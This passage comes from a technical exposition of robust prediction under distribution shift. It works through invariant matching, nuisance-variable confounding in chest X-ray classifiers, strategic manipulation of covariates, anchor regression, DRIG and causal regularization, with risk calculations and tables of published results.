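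The search often selected relations that the theory does not guarantee. The theory requires both the set of covariates used to predict Y and the set used to predict the other covariate to contain every parent whose coefficient changes. The first set met this condition in 94% of the selected relations, but the second did in only 75%. When Du and Xiang also intervened on covariates, the corresponding figures were 70% and 72%, and the method still beat its competitors by a large margin. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some of the other relations may also have been valid. In these mixed experiments, Du and Xiang did not intervene on one child of Y. When they gradually intervened on that child as well, the median error rose little at first, but the errors varied much more between datasets.

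Du and Xiang also predicted COVID-19 case numbers in US cities and counties from March to September 2020, using 12 variables that change over time, such as temperature, social distancing and the number of tests. They trained on five western cities, including Los Angeles and Seattle, and tested on eight other places, mostly in the east. The table shows average squared errors, with cases counted in thousands. The conditional invariance penalty is a method for finding features whose distribution given the outcome is the same in all training environments.

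| Method | Four places with under 50,000 cases | Four places with over 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant matching | 0.117 | 0.506 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.168 | 0.554 |
| Anchor regression | 0.176 | 0.555 |
| Stabilised regression | 0.149 | 0.523 |
| Conditional invariance penalty | 0.107 | 0.624 |

Averaged over all eight places, invariant matching has the lowest error, but this is weak evidence for the method. It was the most accurate in only two places, New York County and Houston, and ordinary regression beat it in three. In the group with fewer cases, its advantage over ordinary regression comes mainly from New York County, where its error was 0.161 and ordinary regression's was 0.409. Without that county, ordinary regression has the lower average error, 0.088 compared with 0.102.

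The causal structure of the COVID data is also unknown. Stabilised regression found no set of covariates with a stable relationship to case numbers, which suggests that the outcome's equation differed between the cities. A stricter version of invariant matching, which also requires the prediction errors to have the same mean and variance in every training environment, found no suitable relation either. The noise variance may therefore have changed too, in which case the relation that gives the risk of 1/2 in the linear model no longer holds.

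## When the effects of the outcome are themselves intervened on

The inverse predictor and invariant matching both require at least one effect that still responds to the outcome as it did in training. This condition fails if, for example, a clinic changes its symptom questionnaire or patients start to exaggerate. Now suppose that interventions change only the equation for C, and severity still arises from exposure as before.

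### The mirror image of an intervention on the outcome

The table gives the risks for the same four kinds of intervention as before, this time on C.

| Intervention on C | P | (P + C)/2 | C | Constant 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Shift by 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 10 | 2 |
| Noise variance raised to 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 9 | 2 |
| Coefficient changed from 1 to −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 9 | 2 |
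| Hard, mean 0, variance 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

P keeps its risk of 1 throughout. For the first three predictors, a shift of 3 in C gives the same risks as a shift of 3 in Y, but in reverse order. The error of the regression (P + C)/2 is half of (Y − P) − (C − Y), so adding 3 to either gap raises its risk by the same amount. This symmetry is not exact for hard interventions. The regression had a risk of 1 when Y was replaced with an independent draw, but it has a risk of 2 when C is replaced. Once C is independent of Y, the −Y in C − Y makes the two gaps negatively correlated, so their contributions to the error reinforce each other.

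We cannot tell from unlabelled test cases which of the two shifts has occurred, because the joint distribution of P and C is the same after either one, with the mean of C rising to 3 and the mean of P staying at 0. A wrong guess can greatly increase the risk. Invariant matching had a risk of 1/2 after the shift in Y, but after the shift in C its predictions are 3 too high on average and its risk is 9.5.

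### What it means for an effect to be useless

An effect is useless for a class of interventions if the minimax predictor gives it no weight. By the second step of the optimality argument, C is useless if the class includes a hard intervention that replaces C with independent noise.

An analyst who observes no causes of Y does worse. Under the hard intervention, any function f(C) has risk 2 + E[f(C)²], so the minimax predictor is the constant 0, the mean of Y, and its risk is 2, the variance of Y. For this reason, *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* calls the rule "predict from the causes" vacuous when the outcome causes all the covariates.

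An effect can be useless for worst-case prediction even if it is informative in every test distribution, as in the earlier example that pairs the training distribution with its mirror image, C = −Y + e_C. The same is true without P. If the noise is Gaussian, the risks of any function f(C) in the two distributions average 2 + E[f(C)²], so the constant 0 is again minimax. Unlabelled cases do not help an analyst who sees only C, because C has the same distribution in both.

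Bounded shifts never make C useless, but its value falls quickly as the bound grows. If interventions can shift C by at most B in either direction, the best linear predictor from C alone has weight 2/(3 + B²) and worst-case risk 2(1 + B²)/(3 + B²). For B = 3, the weight is 1/6 and the risk is 5/3, compared with 2 for the constant predictor. If P is also available, the best weight on C for B = 3 is 1/11, which lowers the worst-case risk only from 1 to 10/11.

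### Features that survive

Interventions may also change only some of the information that the effects carry about the outcome. A conditionally invariant feature is a function of the covariates whose distribution given the outcome is the same in every environment. Any predictor that uses only such a feature has the same class-conditional risks in every environment, because those risks depend only on that distribution.

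Such a feature can exist even if every covariate is unstable. Kühne and colleagues give an example in which Y is standard normal, X₁ is Y plus noise, and X₂ is only noise. Both noise terms have variance 1. Each environment shifts X₁ and X₂ by the same amount. The difference X₁ − X₂ cancels the shift, so its distribution given Y never changes. The predictor (X₁ − X₂)/3 therefore has a risk of 2/3 in every such environment, while the best constant has a risk of 1.

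But the cancellation depends on the two shifts staying equal. If an intervention replaces X₁ with independent noise, the risk of (X₁ − X₂)/3 rises to at least 11/9, which is higher than the constant's risk. Nothing in the training environments reveals this, so a feature can pass every test of invariance on past data and still fail under a new kind of intervention.

### A nuisance that changes its association with the outcome

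In the best-studied case, a nuisance variable V affects the covariates. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) uses the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Pneumonia (Y) and the patient's sex (V) both affect the image (X). Neither causes the other, but they may be associated, for instance because of how a hospital selects its patients. A network trained on such data can use signs of the patient's sex in the image as evidence of pneumonia.

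Makar and D'Amour allow the distribution of V given Y to change in any way, while the prevalence of pneumonia and the distribution of images given both Y and V stay the same. The distribution of images given Y alone changes, so this is not label shift.

Suppose that 90% of pneumonia patients are women and 90% of healthy patients are men. A classifier that relies on sex misclassifies 5% of women with pneumonia and of healthy men, but 40% of men with pneumonia and of healthy women. Its overall error is 8.5%. If sex and pneumonia become unrelated, the error rises to 22.5%, and if the association reverses, it rises to 36.5%. A classifier that misclassifies 15% of each of the four groups has an error of 15% in all three situations.

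Makar and D'Amour prove the general result by splitting the risk in the same way. Let R_vy be the expected loss among cases with nuisance value v and outcome y. It is the same in every test distribution, because the distribution of images given v and y is fixed. The risk in test distribution t is

R_t = Σ_y P(y) [P_t(V=0 | y) R_0y + P_t(V=1 | y) R_1y].

Suppose that the prediction f(X) is independent of V given Y. Then the loss is also independent of V given Y, so R_0y = R_1y. Since the weights in the brackets sum to 1, the bracket equals this common loss whatever the weights are. The risk is therefore the same in every test distribution.

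A predictor with a fixed risk can still have a high one. *DISCO* (2025) notes that a predictor that always gives the same answer trivially satisfies a similar condition. To identify the best invariant predictor, Makar and D'Amour also assume that pneumonia affects the image only through certain features X*, which can be computed from the image and are independent of sex given pneumonia. The best invariant predictor is then E[Y | X*].

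The argument is similar to the one for the direct causes. The class includes an unconfounded distribution in which V and Y are independent. Under that distribution, signs of sex don't help predict pneumonia, so no predictor has a lower risk than E[Y | X*]. Since the risk of E[Y | X*] is the same throughout the class, every other predictor has a worst-case risk at least as high. The extra assumption is not always plausible. Makar and D'Amour mention heart conditions, which look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so no single set of features represents the disease independently of age.

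Conditioning on the outcome is essential. Fairness researchers call independence of f(X) and V given Y "separation", and they also study a criterion that requires overall independence of f(X) and V. In the worked example, with an overall prevalence of 30%, about 79% of the women have pneumonia but fewer than 5% of the men, so accurate predictions must be higher on average for women. A network can equalise the averages only by losing accuracy, for example by using sex to lower its predictions for women relative to men. Makar and D'Amour prove that the best invariant predictor violates overall independence whenever V and Y are associated and X* is informative.

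### Training as if the nuisance were unrelated

The unconfounded distribution also suggests a way to train the predictor. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give each training case the weight

u(y, v) = P(y)P(v) / P(y, v).

In the weighted data, V and Y are independent. The method needs V in training but not for new cases. With the proportions above, a man with pneumonia has a weight of 6.6 and a woman with pneumonia a weight of 0.38. Men with pneumonia make up 3% of the data but about 20% of the total weight, so a few unusual images can have a large influence.

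To reduce this variability, Makar and colleagues add a penalty on the difference between the network's internal representations of men and women, again in the weighted data. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. The penalty is appropriate after weighting because weighting makes X* independent of sex. In the unweighted data, the penalty would force the representations to be independent of sex even though X* is not, which would make the predictions less accurate.

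One could instead penalise the difference between men and women separately for each diagnosis, which directly matches the condition in the proof. In practice this splits the data too finely, because networks learn from small batches and a batch of 64 images would contain about two men with pneumonia.

Makar and colleagues tested these options on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They left out many healthy women to create a strong association between sex and pneumonia. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), averaged over five runs. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random healthy one.

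| Training method | Same association as in training | Association removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty within each diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weighting and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combined method performs best after the shift, but it is not invariant. AUROC depends only on how the predictions are distributed among ill and healthy patients, so it would stay constant if the predictions were exactly independent of sex given the diagnosis. The combined method's AUROC falls by 0.10, about as much as the standard network's. The penalty within each diagnosis keeps AUROC closest to constant, but at a lower level. The standard network's results varied widely between runs, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain.

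Makar and D'Amour used 21,232 X-ray studies from the same collection and varied the association from 10% to 95% across six test sets. The standard network did best at 90%, the association in its training data, and got worse quickly as the association weakened and reversed. Penalising overall differences between the sexes led the network to use sex in reverse. The network trained with both weighting and the penalty relied on sex least. Methods that came closer to separation also had more stable risks, as the proof predicts.

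Weighting may matter more than the penalty. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, studied text classifiers trained on documents from two sources, such as clinical notes from two sites. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in testing they reversed this. Across three datasets, the standard classifier's accuracy in its worst group averaged 0.57. Discarding training cases until source and label were unrelated raised this to 0.65. A maximum-mean-discrepancy penalty reached 0.58, and a method designed to make the representation independent of the source given the label reached 0.56. These results cover a single, binary nuisance. Tan and colleagues point out that discarding cases requires a very large sample if the nuisance has many rare values.

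### When nobody has recorded the nuisance

Analysts often do not know which nuisances matter. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance differed between clinics, possibly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. With data from several clinics, analysts can look for features that are independent of the clinic given the disease, without measuring any of these factors.

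The right condition depends on the causal structure. Wang and Veitch show that this one follows from insensitivity to the nuisance when the outcome causes the relevant features. When those features instead cause the outcome, the corresponding condition is that the outcome is independent of the clinic given the features. Enforcing the wrong condition can make a predictor more dependent on the nuisance.

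Even a perfectly invariant feature does not give one predictor that is best everywhere, because the best use of the feature depends on the prevalence of the outcome. Wang and Veitch derive the risk of a fixed predictor f in a new environment e′ from its losses in a training environment e:

R_e′(f) = E_e[ (P_e′(Y)/P_e(Y)) · L(Y, f(X)) ],

where L is the loss. As with label shift, only the weights of the class-conditional risks change. It follows that the risk can grow at most by the largest of the ratios P_e′(y)/P_e(y).

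This bound can be very loose for a rare outcome. If prevalence rises from 1% to 10%, the bound allows a tenfold increase in risk. But a classifier that misses 20% of the sick and misclassifies 10% of the healthy would have an error of 10.1% before the change and 11% after it. The largest class-conditional risk limits the error whatever the class proportions, and here it gives a tighter bound of 20%. Wang and Veitch conclude that a predictor built on invariant features will be close to optimal if prevalence changes little. They believe, but have not measured, that such limited changes are common in practice.

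Changes in prevalence also cause problems for invariant risk minimisation, a popular method that looks for features on which the same predictor is optimal in every environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives the example of classifying the sentiment of a text. If the writer's sentiment determines the choice of words, a change in the share of positive texts can be a label shift, so the best predictor differs between environments. Requiring the predictors to agree can then rule out the stable features. Wang and Veitch propose first weighting the environments so that they have the same class proportions. They note that many users of the method already do this, often without reporting it, and treat it as only a technical convenience.

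An analyst can also intervene on the effects during training, for example by changing the brightness of each photograph. Wang and Veitch show that penalising any difference between a network's representations of the original and altered images yields the best invariant predictor, whatever the causal structure, if the changes cover every value of the nuisance and leave the disease-related features alone. The analyst must therefore know which features are safe to alter, because changing the colours in a photograph of a bird, for instance, may turn it into a picture of another species.

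None of these methods guarantees that a useful invariant feature exists. If interventions can replace every effect with noise, there is none. Goddard and Xiang (2026) observe in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* that work on such features generally assumes they exist without showing how to construct them. Wang and Veitch leave open how often real changes between environments have an invariant part.

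### When people manipulate the effects

Interventions on effects are sometimes deliberate. Kühne and colleagues study prediction-intervention games, in which one party publishes a predictor and another responds by changing some of the covariates. In their main example, an insurer predicts the probability of a claim from a car's colour and its number of safety features, and sets the premium accordingly. Both covariates are correlated with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A customer who installs safety features therefore lowers both the premium and the probability of a claim, while choosing a different colour may lower only the premium.

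A predictor based on the causes of the outcome resists such gaming, because people can get a more favorable prediction only by changing a cause, which generally changes the outcome too. In the running example, patients who want priority for treatment might exaggerate their symptom scores by 3. Their predicted severity would rise by 3 under C, by 3/2 under (P + C)/2 and not at all under P.

Excluding a manipulable covariate can make predictions less accurate for some people, as credit scoring shows. Some US credit scores include accounts on which the applicant is only an authorised user. For a fee, companies add applicants to a stranger's well-managed account, which improves their credit record but not their repayment behaviour. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category. The scoring company FICO announced in 2007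 that it would ignore these accounts, but after warnings that this might break a rule on credit shared between spouses, it reduced their weight instead. According to the same research, leaving them out would not have noticeably changed overall accuracy, but would have made the scores less accurate for people with at most two accounts of their own.

Reducing the weight can be sensible even without a legal reason, because people have less to gain from manipulating a covariate that counts for less. For example, suppose the predictor is (1 − b)P + bC and each patient adds bk to the symptom score, where k varies between patients independently of everything else, with mean 0 and standard deviation 6. With equal weights on P and C, the risk is 2.75, the same as after a shift by 3. The best weight on C is about 0.2, which gives a risk of 0.74, compared with 1 for P alone. But to find this weight,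 the analyst has to know how strongly people will respond, and Kühne and colleagues stress that this is often unknown.

Effects that nobody can manipulate are safer to predict from. Suppose a blood test T equals Y plus independent noise of variance 1, and patients can influence it only by changing how ill they are. The predictor (P + T)/2 then has a risk of 1/2 however much they exaggerate their symptoms. In general, the safe set of variables is the stable blanket defined earlier. Kühne and colleagues prove that, under any permitted intervention, no predictor that excludes the manipulable effects and everything downstream of them has a lower risk than the one based on the stable blanket. If manipulation can also remove the outcome's influence on the excluded effects, the stable blanket predictor is minimax among all predictors.

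Adding safe effects can still increase the predictor's risk if it changes what people choose to do. Kühne and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when people want a higher or lower prediction and weigh it against the cost of manipulation, or when they want to maximise the predictor's error. It can happen with other motives, as in one of their examples, where people want to keep the average squared prediction low. They choose between two settings, and an additional effect reveals the outcome perfectly in only one of them. When the predictor uses only the causes, people choose that setting, and the risk is 2/9. When the predictor also uses the effect, they choose the other setting, and the risk rises to 1/4.

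A predictor built on causes can fail when one of them is missing from the data. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points to the case where an intervention changes how the missing causes relate to the observed ones. For example, cars with safety features may have fewer claims partly because cautious drivers buy them. If a discount leads careless drivers to buy them too, claims become more likely for cars with the same features, and a predictor based on this observed cause will predict too few.

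It can also be hard to find out which effects are safe. Kühne and colleagues tested their approach on a light tunnel, a physical device with adjustable lamps and several light sensors. The outcome was a binary variable derived from one infrared sensor, and a simulated opponent could choose among up to 49 interventions on two other sensors to lower the average prediction. The opponent succeeded only against the predictor that used all the variables, which also had the highest error when many interventions were available. A causal graph based on published information about the device suggested that only the lamp settings were safe, but the data contradicted some of the independencies it implied, perhaps because background light affected several sensors. A method that used three training environments instead of the graph selected the lamp settings and two further sensors, and the resulting predictor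 had a lower error than one that used only the lamp settings.

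## Interventions on the outcome and its effects together

In the running example, P is a safe predictor as long as the equation for Y stays the same, and C is safe as long as the equation for C stays the same. But both equations can change at once, for example when a new strain arrives in the same month as a new symptom questionnaire. If both can change without limit, no predictor is safe.

### Changes that the covariates do not reveal

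Suppose everyone becomes more ill by t points, and the new questionnaire scores everyone t points lower than the old one would have. The equations become

Y = P + t + e_Y  
C = Y − t + e_C = P + e_Y + e_C.

The two changes cancel in C, so P and C have the same joint distribution as in training, even though every patient's severity has risen by t.

Let f(P, C) be any predictor, linear or not, and let U be its error in training. The intervention does not alter its predictions, so its error becomes U + t and its risk becomes

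E[(U + t)²] = E[U²] + 2tE[U] + t².

If both shifts can also have the opposite sign, the risks for t and −t have average E[U²] + t². The larger of the two is at least this average, so the worst-case risk of every predictor grows without limit as t grows.

With Gaussian noise, no predictor has a training risk below 1/2, so none has a worst-case risk below 1/2 + t² over this pair of interventions. The training regression (P + C)/2 attains that bound, while P and C each have a risk of 1 + t².

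Unlabelled test cases do not help, however many there are, because they look exactly like training cases. A few labelled test cases reduce the risk a great deal, because the average error of (P + C)/2 on them estimates t. Subtracting that average from the prediction leaves a risk of 1/2 + 1/(2n) with n labelled cases, or 0.55 with ten.

### A criterion for linear models

In a linear model, we can work out exactly which sets of unlimited shifts leave a safe predictor. Let c_j be the change in the covariates X when variable j shifts by one unit, including everything that follows from the shift, and let r_j be the change in Y. If each variable j shifts by s_j, the error of the linear predictor bᵀX changes by

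Σ_j s_j (r_j − bᵀc_j).

The risk stays bounded for all values of s_j exactly when every bracket is zero, that is, when bᵀc_j = r_j for each variable that can shift. The risk is then constant. For the predictor aP + vC in the running example, the conditions are as follows.

| Variable shifted by 1 | Change in P | Change in C | Change in Y | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | a + v = 1 |
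| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | v = 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | v = 0 |

If P and C can shift, the only solution is P. If P and Y can shift, the only solution is C. If Y and C can shift, the conditions contradict each other.

A system of linear equations has no solution exactly when some combination of the equations has zero on the left and a nonzero number on the right. Here, that means there are shifts s_j with Σ s_j c_j = 0 but Σ s_j r_j ≠ 0. Together, these shifts change Y without changing any covariate. So, by the argument of the previous section, if no linear predictor has bounded risk, no nonlinear predictor does either.

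Suppose the analyst observes every variable except Y. An invisible combination of shifts that moves Y by t must then leave every other variable fixed. Since the parents of Y stay fixed, the combination must shift the equation for Y by t. To keep each child of Y fixed, it must also shift the child's equation by −t times the coefficient of Y in that equation. No other variable needs to shift. Unlimited shifts therefore leave no safe predictor exactly when they can act on Y and on every child of Y.

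The worst-case risk is therefore finite if the shifts leave at least one child of Y alone. Suppose Y affects both the symptom score C and a blood test T = Y + e_T, and shifts can act on Y and C but not T. The shifts in Y require the weights on C and T to sum to 1, and the shifts in C require the weight on C to be 0. Predicting Y with T alone satisfies both conditions and has a risk of 1.

An untouched variable further downstream is not as useful. Suppose a doctor grants D days of sick leave based on the score, so that D = C + e_D. Shifting either Y or C by one unit moves both C and D by one unit. To keep the prediction error unchanged, the weights on C and D would have to sum to 1 for shifts in Y and to 0 for shifts in C, which is impossible. D can help only if severity also affects it directly. If D = C + Y + e_D, then D − C equals Y + e_D, which predicts Y with a risk of 1 however the equations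 for Y and C change.

### When the changes are limited

The impossibility result requires both shifts to be unlimited. Suppose instead that interventions add independent random quantities with mean zero to the two equations, with a variance of at most D² for Y and K² for C. For the predictor (1 − v)P + vC, the error is

(1 − v)(Y − P) − v(C − Y).

The gap Y − P now has a variance of up to 1 + D², and C − Y has a variance of up to 1 + K². The worst-case risk is therefore (1 − v)²(1 + D²) + v²(1 + K²), which is smallest for

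v = (1 + D²) / (2 + D² + K²).

P gets the remaining weight, and the worst-case risk is

(1 + D²)(1 + K²) / (2 + D² + K²).

If the noises and shifts are Gaussian, no function of P and C has a smaller worst-case risk, because this predictor is the conditional mean of Y when both variances are at their limits. Shifts in P also do not increase its risk, because the weights sum to 1.

| D² | K² | Best weight on C | Its risk | Risk of P | Risk of C | Risk of (P + C)/2 |
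|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 10/11 | 0.91 | 10 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 9 | 1/11 | 0.91 | 1 | 10 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 5/6 | 1.67 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 99 | 99 | 1/2 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 9 | unlimited | 0 | 10 | 10 | unlimited | unlimited |

The best risk is always below both 1 + D² and 1 + K², so it stays bounded as long as changes to one of the two equations are limited.

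The formula depends on the shifts being independent. If they can take any values between −3 and 3, an opponent can give them opposite signs. The smallest worst-case risk is then 9.5, compared with 5 for independent shifts with a variance of 9.

The analyst also has to know which equation changes more. Someone who expects D² = 9 and K² = 0 would give C a weight of 10/11. If the equation for C changes instead, this predictor's risk is 8.3, three times that of the training regression.

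Unlabelled test cases show only the sum of the two variances, not how it is divided, because the variance of C given P is 2 + D² + K². When the analyst knows only the sum, equal weights are minimax in the Gaussian case, because (P + C)/2 has the same risk however the sum is divided and is the best possible predictor when the two parts are equal.

### Anchor regression

An analyst who does not know D and K can try to infer them from differences between training environments. In anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, these differences come from an anchor, a recorded variable such as the hospital or the year that influences the system but is not influenced by it. Unlike an instrumental variable, which may affect the outcome only through the covariates, an anchor may also act directly on the outcome and on hidden variables.

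Let R = Y − bᵀX be the error of a linear predictor, and let R_A be the best linear prediction of that error from the anchor. Anchor regression minimises

E[(R − R_A)²] + γE[R_A²].

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises errors that vary systematically with the anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, this sum equals the worst-case risk over shifts that push the variables in the same directions as the anchor did in training, with a mean square up to γ times as large. The analyst does not need to know which variables the anchor acts on, because the protection covers shifts in Y if the anchor acts on Y.

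For example, let the anchor A be 1 in half of the training data and −1 in the other half, and let it shift Y by 3A. Anchor regression then gives C a weight of (1 + 9γ)/(2 + 9γ), the weight derived above for D² = 9γ and K² = 0. This weight rises from 10/11 for ordinary regression (γ = 1) towards 1 as γ grows.

Now suppose the anchor also shifts C by 3A. The systematic part of the error is then 3(1 − 2v)A, so the weight on C tends to 1/2. The resulting predictor, (P + C)/2, has a risk of 1/2 however far Y and C shift, as long as they shift by the same amount in the same direction. If they shift by t in opposite directions, its risk is 1/2 + t².

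If the anchor shifts C by −3A instead, the systematic part of the error is 3A for every choice of weights. This is the invisible combination again, but here we can detect it in the training data, because the average outcome varies with the anchor and the average covariates do not. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the general condition for avoiding this problem projectability. It requires that some linear predictor have an error uncorrelated with the anchors in training, which they note can be tested. They also prove that a linear predictor's errors keep the same distribution under every shift the anchors could produce, however large, exactly when its error is uncorrelated with the anchors in training. This is the criterion above, applied to the directions in which the anchors act instead of to shifts in single variables.

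In one of their examples, the shift acts on a hidden common cause of the covariate and the outcome. A predictor with the true causal coefficient does worse than both ordinary regression and anchor regression with γ = 5, whatever the size of the shift. The causal coefficient protects against shifts that act directly on the covariate, and this example has none.

Choosing γ means deciding how much larger future shifts might be than past ones. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give γ another interpretation for Gaussian data with a single continuous anchor, where setting it to about 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the expected squared error across values of the anchor. This makes γ easier to choose, but only for future environments that resemble those in the training data.

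### Using changes in variance

Anchor regression responds only to changes in averages. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend it to changes in variance with the method DRIG, short for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. They assume a linear model whose coefficients are the same in every environment, while the noise in any equation may change, including the noise in the equation for Y. Hidden confounding is allowed. One training environment serves as a reference, in which the noise terms and interventions are smallest. If R_e(b) is the risk in environment e and R_0(b) the risk in the reference environment, DRIG minimises

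R_0(b) + γ Σ_e w_e [R_e(b) − R_0(b)],

where the weights w_e sum to 1. With γ = 0, this is ordinary regression on the reference environment, and with γ = 1 it is ordinary regression on all the data.

To describe the guarantee, let S_e be the matrix of expected products of the noise terms in environment e, with any shifts counted as part of the noise. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over all test distributions whose matrix is no larger than

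S_0 + γ Σ_e w_e (S_e − S_0).

"No larger" means that no weighted sum of the noise terms has a greater mean square than this matrix allows. The method covers both mean shifts and variance changes because both enter S_e. If only the means differ between environments, DRIG and anchor regression coincide.

In the running example, suppose the analyst weights two environments equally. The first is the training distribution, which serves as the reference. In the second, Y and C receive independent random shifts with mean zero and variance 9 for Y and 1 for C. DRIG then gives C the weight derived above with D² = 9γ/2 and K² = γ/2. The weight is 0.79 for γ = 1 and 5/6 for γ = 2, and it approaches 0.9 as γ grows. Anchor regression with the environment as its anchor gives C a weight of 0.79 for every γ, because the average error is zero in both environments.

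Shen and colleagues also derive the limit of DRIG for large γ. If the environments differ enough in every direction of the covariates, the limiting weights are

b* + G⁻¹h.

Here b* is the vector of causal coefficients. G is the average change from the reference environment in the expected products of the covariates with one another, and h is the average change in the expected products of the covariates with the noise of Y. Without interventions on Y or on hidden variables, h is zero and the limit equals the causal coefficients.

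In the running example, suppose the environments shift P and Y independently, with mean squares p and q, and leave the equation for C unchanged. The causal coefficients on P and C are (1, 0). The matrix G has rows (p, p) and (p, p + q), because C inherits both shifts, and h is (0, q), because only C contains the noise of Y. Adding G⁻¹h = (−1, 1) to the causal coefficients gives the limiting weights (0, 1). DRIG therefore reaches the inverse predictor from data in which Y is shifted but the equation for C is not, without any information about the causal graph.

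If C's equation also shifts, and the shift has mean square k, the limiting weight on C is q/(q + k). The risk is then no longer bounded, but this weight makes it grow as slowly as possible when all the shifts grow in the same proportion.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the method with an example in which a covariate X causes Y with a coefficient of 2. The noise terms of X and Y are correlated, and the second training environment shifts both variables. Y has no child, so no predictor can keep its error bounded under unlimited shifts in Y. DRIG can still improve on the causal coefficient because the shifts in X and Y are correlated, so a shift in X partly predicts the shift in Y.

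Their equations give the following risks when the mean squares and products of the test shifts are 2.5 times those of the training shifts, the strength that DRIG with γ = 5 assumes.

| Predictor | Coefficient on X | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| DRIG with γ = 5 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Regression on all training data | 2.35 | 1.05 |
| Causal coefficient | 2 | 1.15 |
| Regression on the reference environment | 2.5 | 1.31 |

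The differences are modest, but DRIG has a lower risk than the causal coefficient at every strength of these shifts.

### DRIG on gene and hospital data

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on measurements of gene activity in single human cells, predicting the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data were 11,485 cells without an intervention and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells each. In each environment, experimenters had intervened on a different one of the ten genes, so one intervention was on the outcome. In the test environments, the interventions were on genes outside the ten.

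As γ increased, the largest error across the test environments fell, and it changed little once γ exceeded about 5. Anchor regression also improved with γ, but both it and group DRO, which minimises the largest risk among the training environments, generally had a larger worst-case error. This comparison covers only the 50 test environments, out of hundreds, in which ordinary regression on the reference data did worst. That suits a study of large shifts but favours methods that differ from ordinary regression.

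The other application was predicting the average heart rate of intensive-care patients between 48 and 72 hours after admission. The training data came from 784 patients in four US regions, and the test data came from 67 patients at a hospital in Boston. DRIG had a lower error than ordinary regression fitted to the pooled training data, but anchor regression and group DRO did not. No training environment qualified as a reference, so the main theorem did not apply. The 67 test patients are also too few to estimate the size of DRIG's advantage well.

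Shen and colleagues also propose versions that use data from the test environment. One, DRIG-A, chooses the environment weights and γ to match the expected products of the test variables. In the running example, suppose one training environment had shifted only Y and another only C. Both shifts raise the variance of C, but only the shift in Y raises the variance of Y, so labelled test cases are needed to weight the two environments. In the gene data, with relatively few labelled test cells, the adaptive versions outperformed every method that used only the training data.

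### Causal regularization

Berarducci and colleagues, whose simulation with a shifted outcome appeared earlier, drop both the linear model and the reference environment. They start from two training environments with risks R_1 and R_2 and minimise

½[R_1(b) + R_2(b)] + (γ/2)(b − b*)ᵀG⁺(b − b*).

Here b* is the method's limit for large γ, described earlier, not the causal coefficient vector. G⁺ is the difference between the two environments in the expected products of the covariates, with negative eigenvalues replaced by their absolute values. This replacement matters when one environment has larger shifts in P and the other has larger shifts in C. In that case, neither environment is the milder one, and the difference in risk has no minimum.

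The expression provably equals the worst-case risk over a class of distributions that expands with γ. This result requires only finite variances, so it holds even if the two environments have different causal graphs. But the class can leave out changes that matter when both Y and its effects shift.

In the running example, suppose the second environment has independent random shifts with variance 9 in both Y and C. The method then gives the same predictors as equally weighted DRIG with γ increased by 1, and b* gives the predictor (P + C)/2. The penalty is zero at b*, so the stated worst-case risk of this predictor is 2.75 for every γ, the average of its risks of 0.5 and 5 in the two training environments. Because 5 exceeds 2.75, the harder training environment lies outside the class however large γ is. DRIG's bound for this predictor is 0.5 + 2.25γ, which grows with the shifts. The stated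 guarantee of causal regularization does not account for the part of the change in Y that is not reflected in the covariates.

With two environments, causal regularization uses more information than anchor regression. The only constraint from a binary anchor is that the average error must be the same in both environments, which is one equation and cannot determine two coefficients. In a simulation where one environment shifted the cause of Y and the other shifted the effect of Y, causal regularization approached the causal coefficients as γ grew, while anchor regression did not.

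Berarducci and colleagues had mixed results with causal regularization on the single-cell data that Shen and colleagues used. They trained on 11,485 cells without an intervention and 1,120 cells with interventions on four of the predictor genes, then tested on 417 other environments. Ordinary regression had the lower error in about 75% of these, though mostly by small margins. When they trained on only 100 cells from each environment, causal regularization had the lower error in about 77%. Some of that gain probably came from more stable estimates in small samples, which other forms of regularization also provide, rather than from anticipating the new interventions.

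### Directions that did not occur in training

Anchor regression, DRIG and causal regularization all extrapolate from differences seen in training. Increasing γ allows for larger shifts in the same directions but adds no new directions. If Y shifted in training and C's own equation did not, a large γ moves all three methods towards using C as the predictor. A later shift of s in C's equation then adds s² to the risk, four times as much as it would for (P + C)/2.

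Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study this limit in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. In their linear model, interventions act only on the covariates, so predicting with the causal coefficients would be safe, but the training data may not be enough to determine them.

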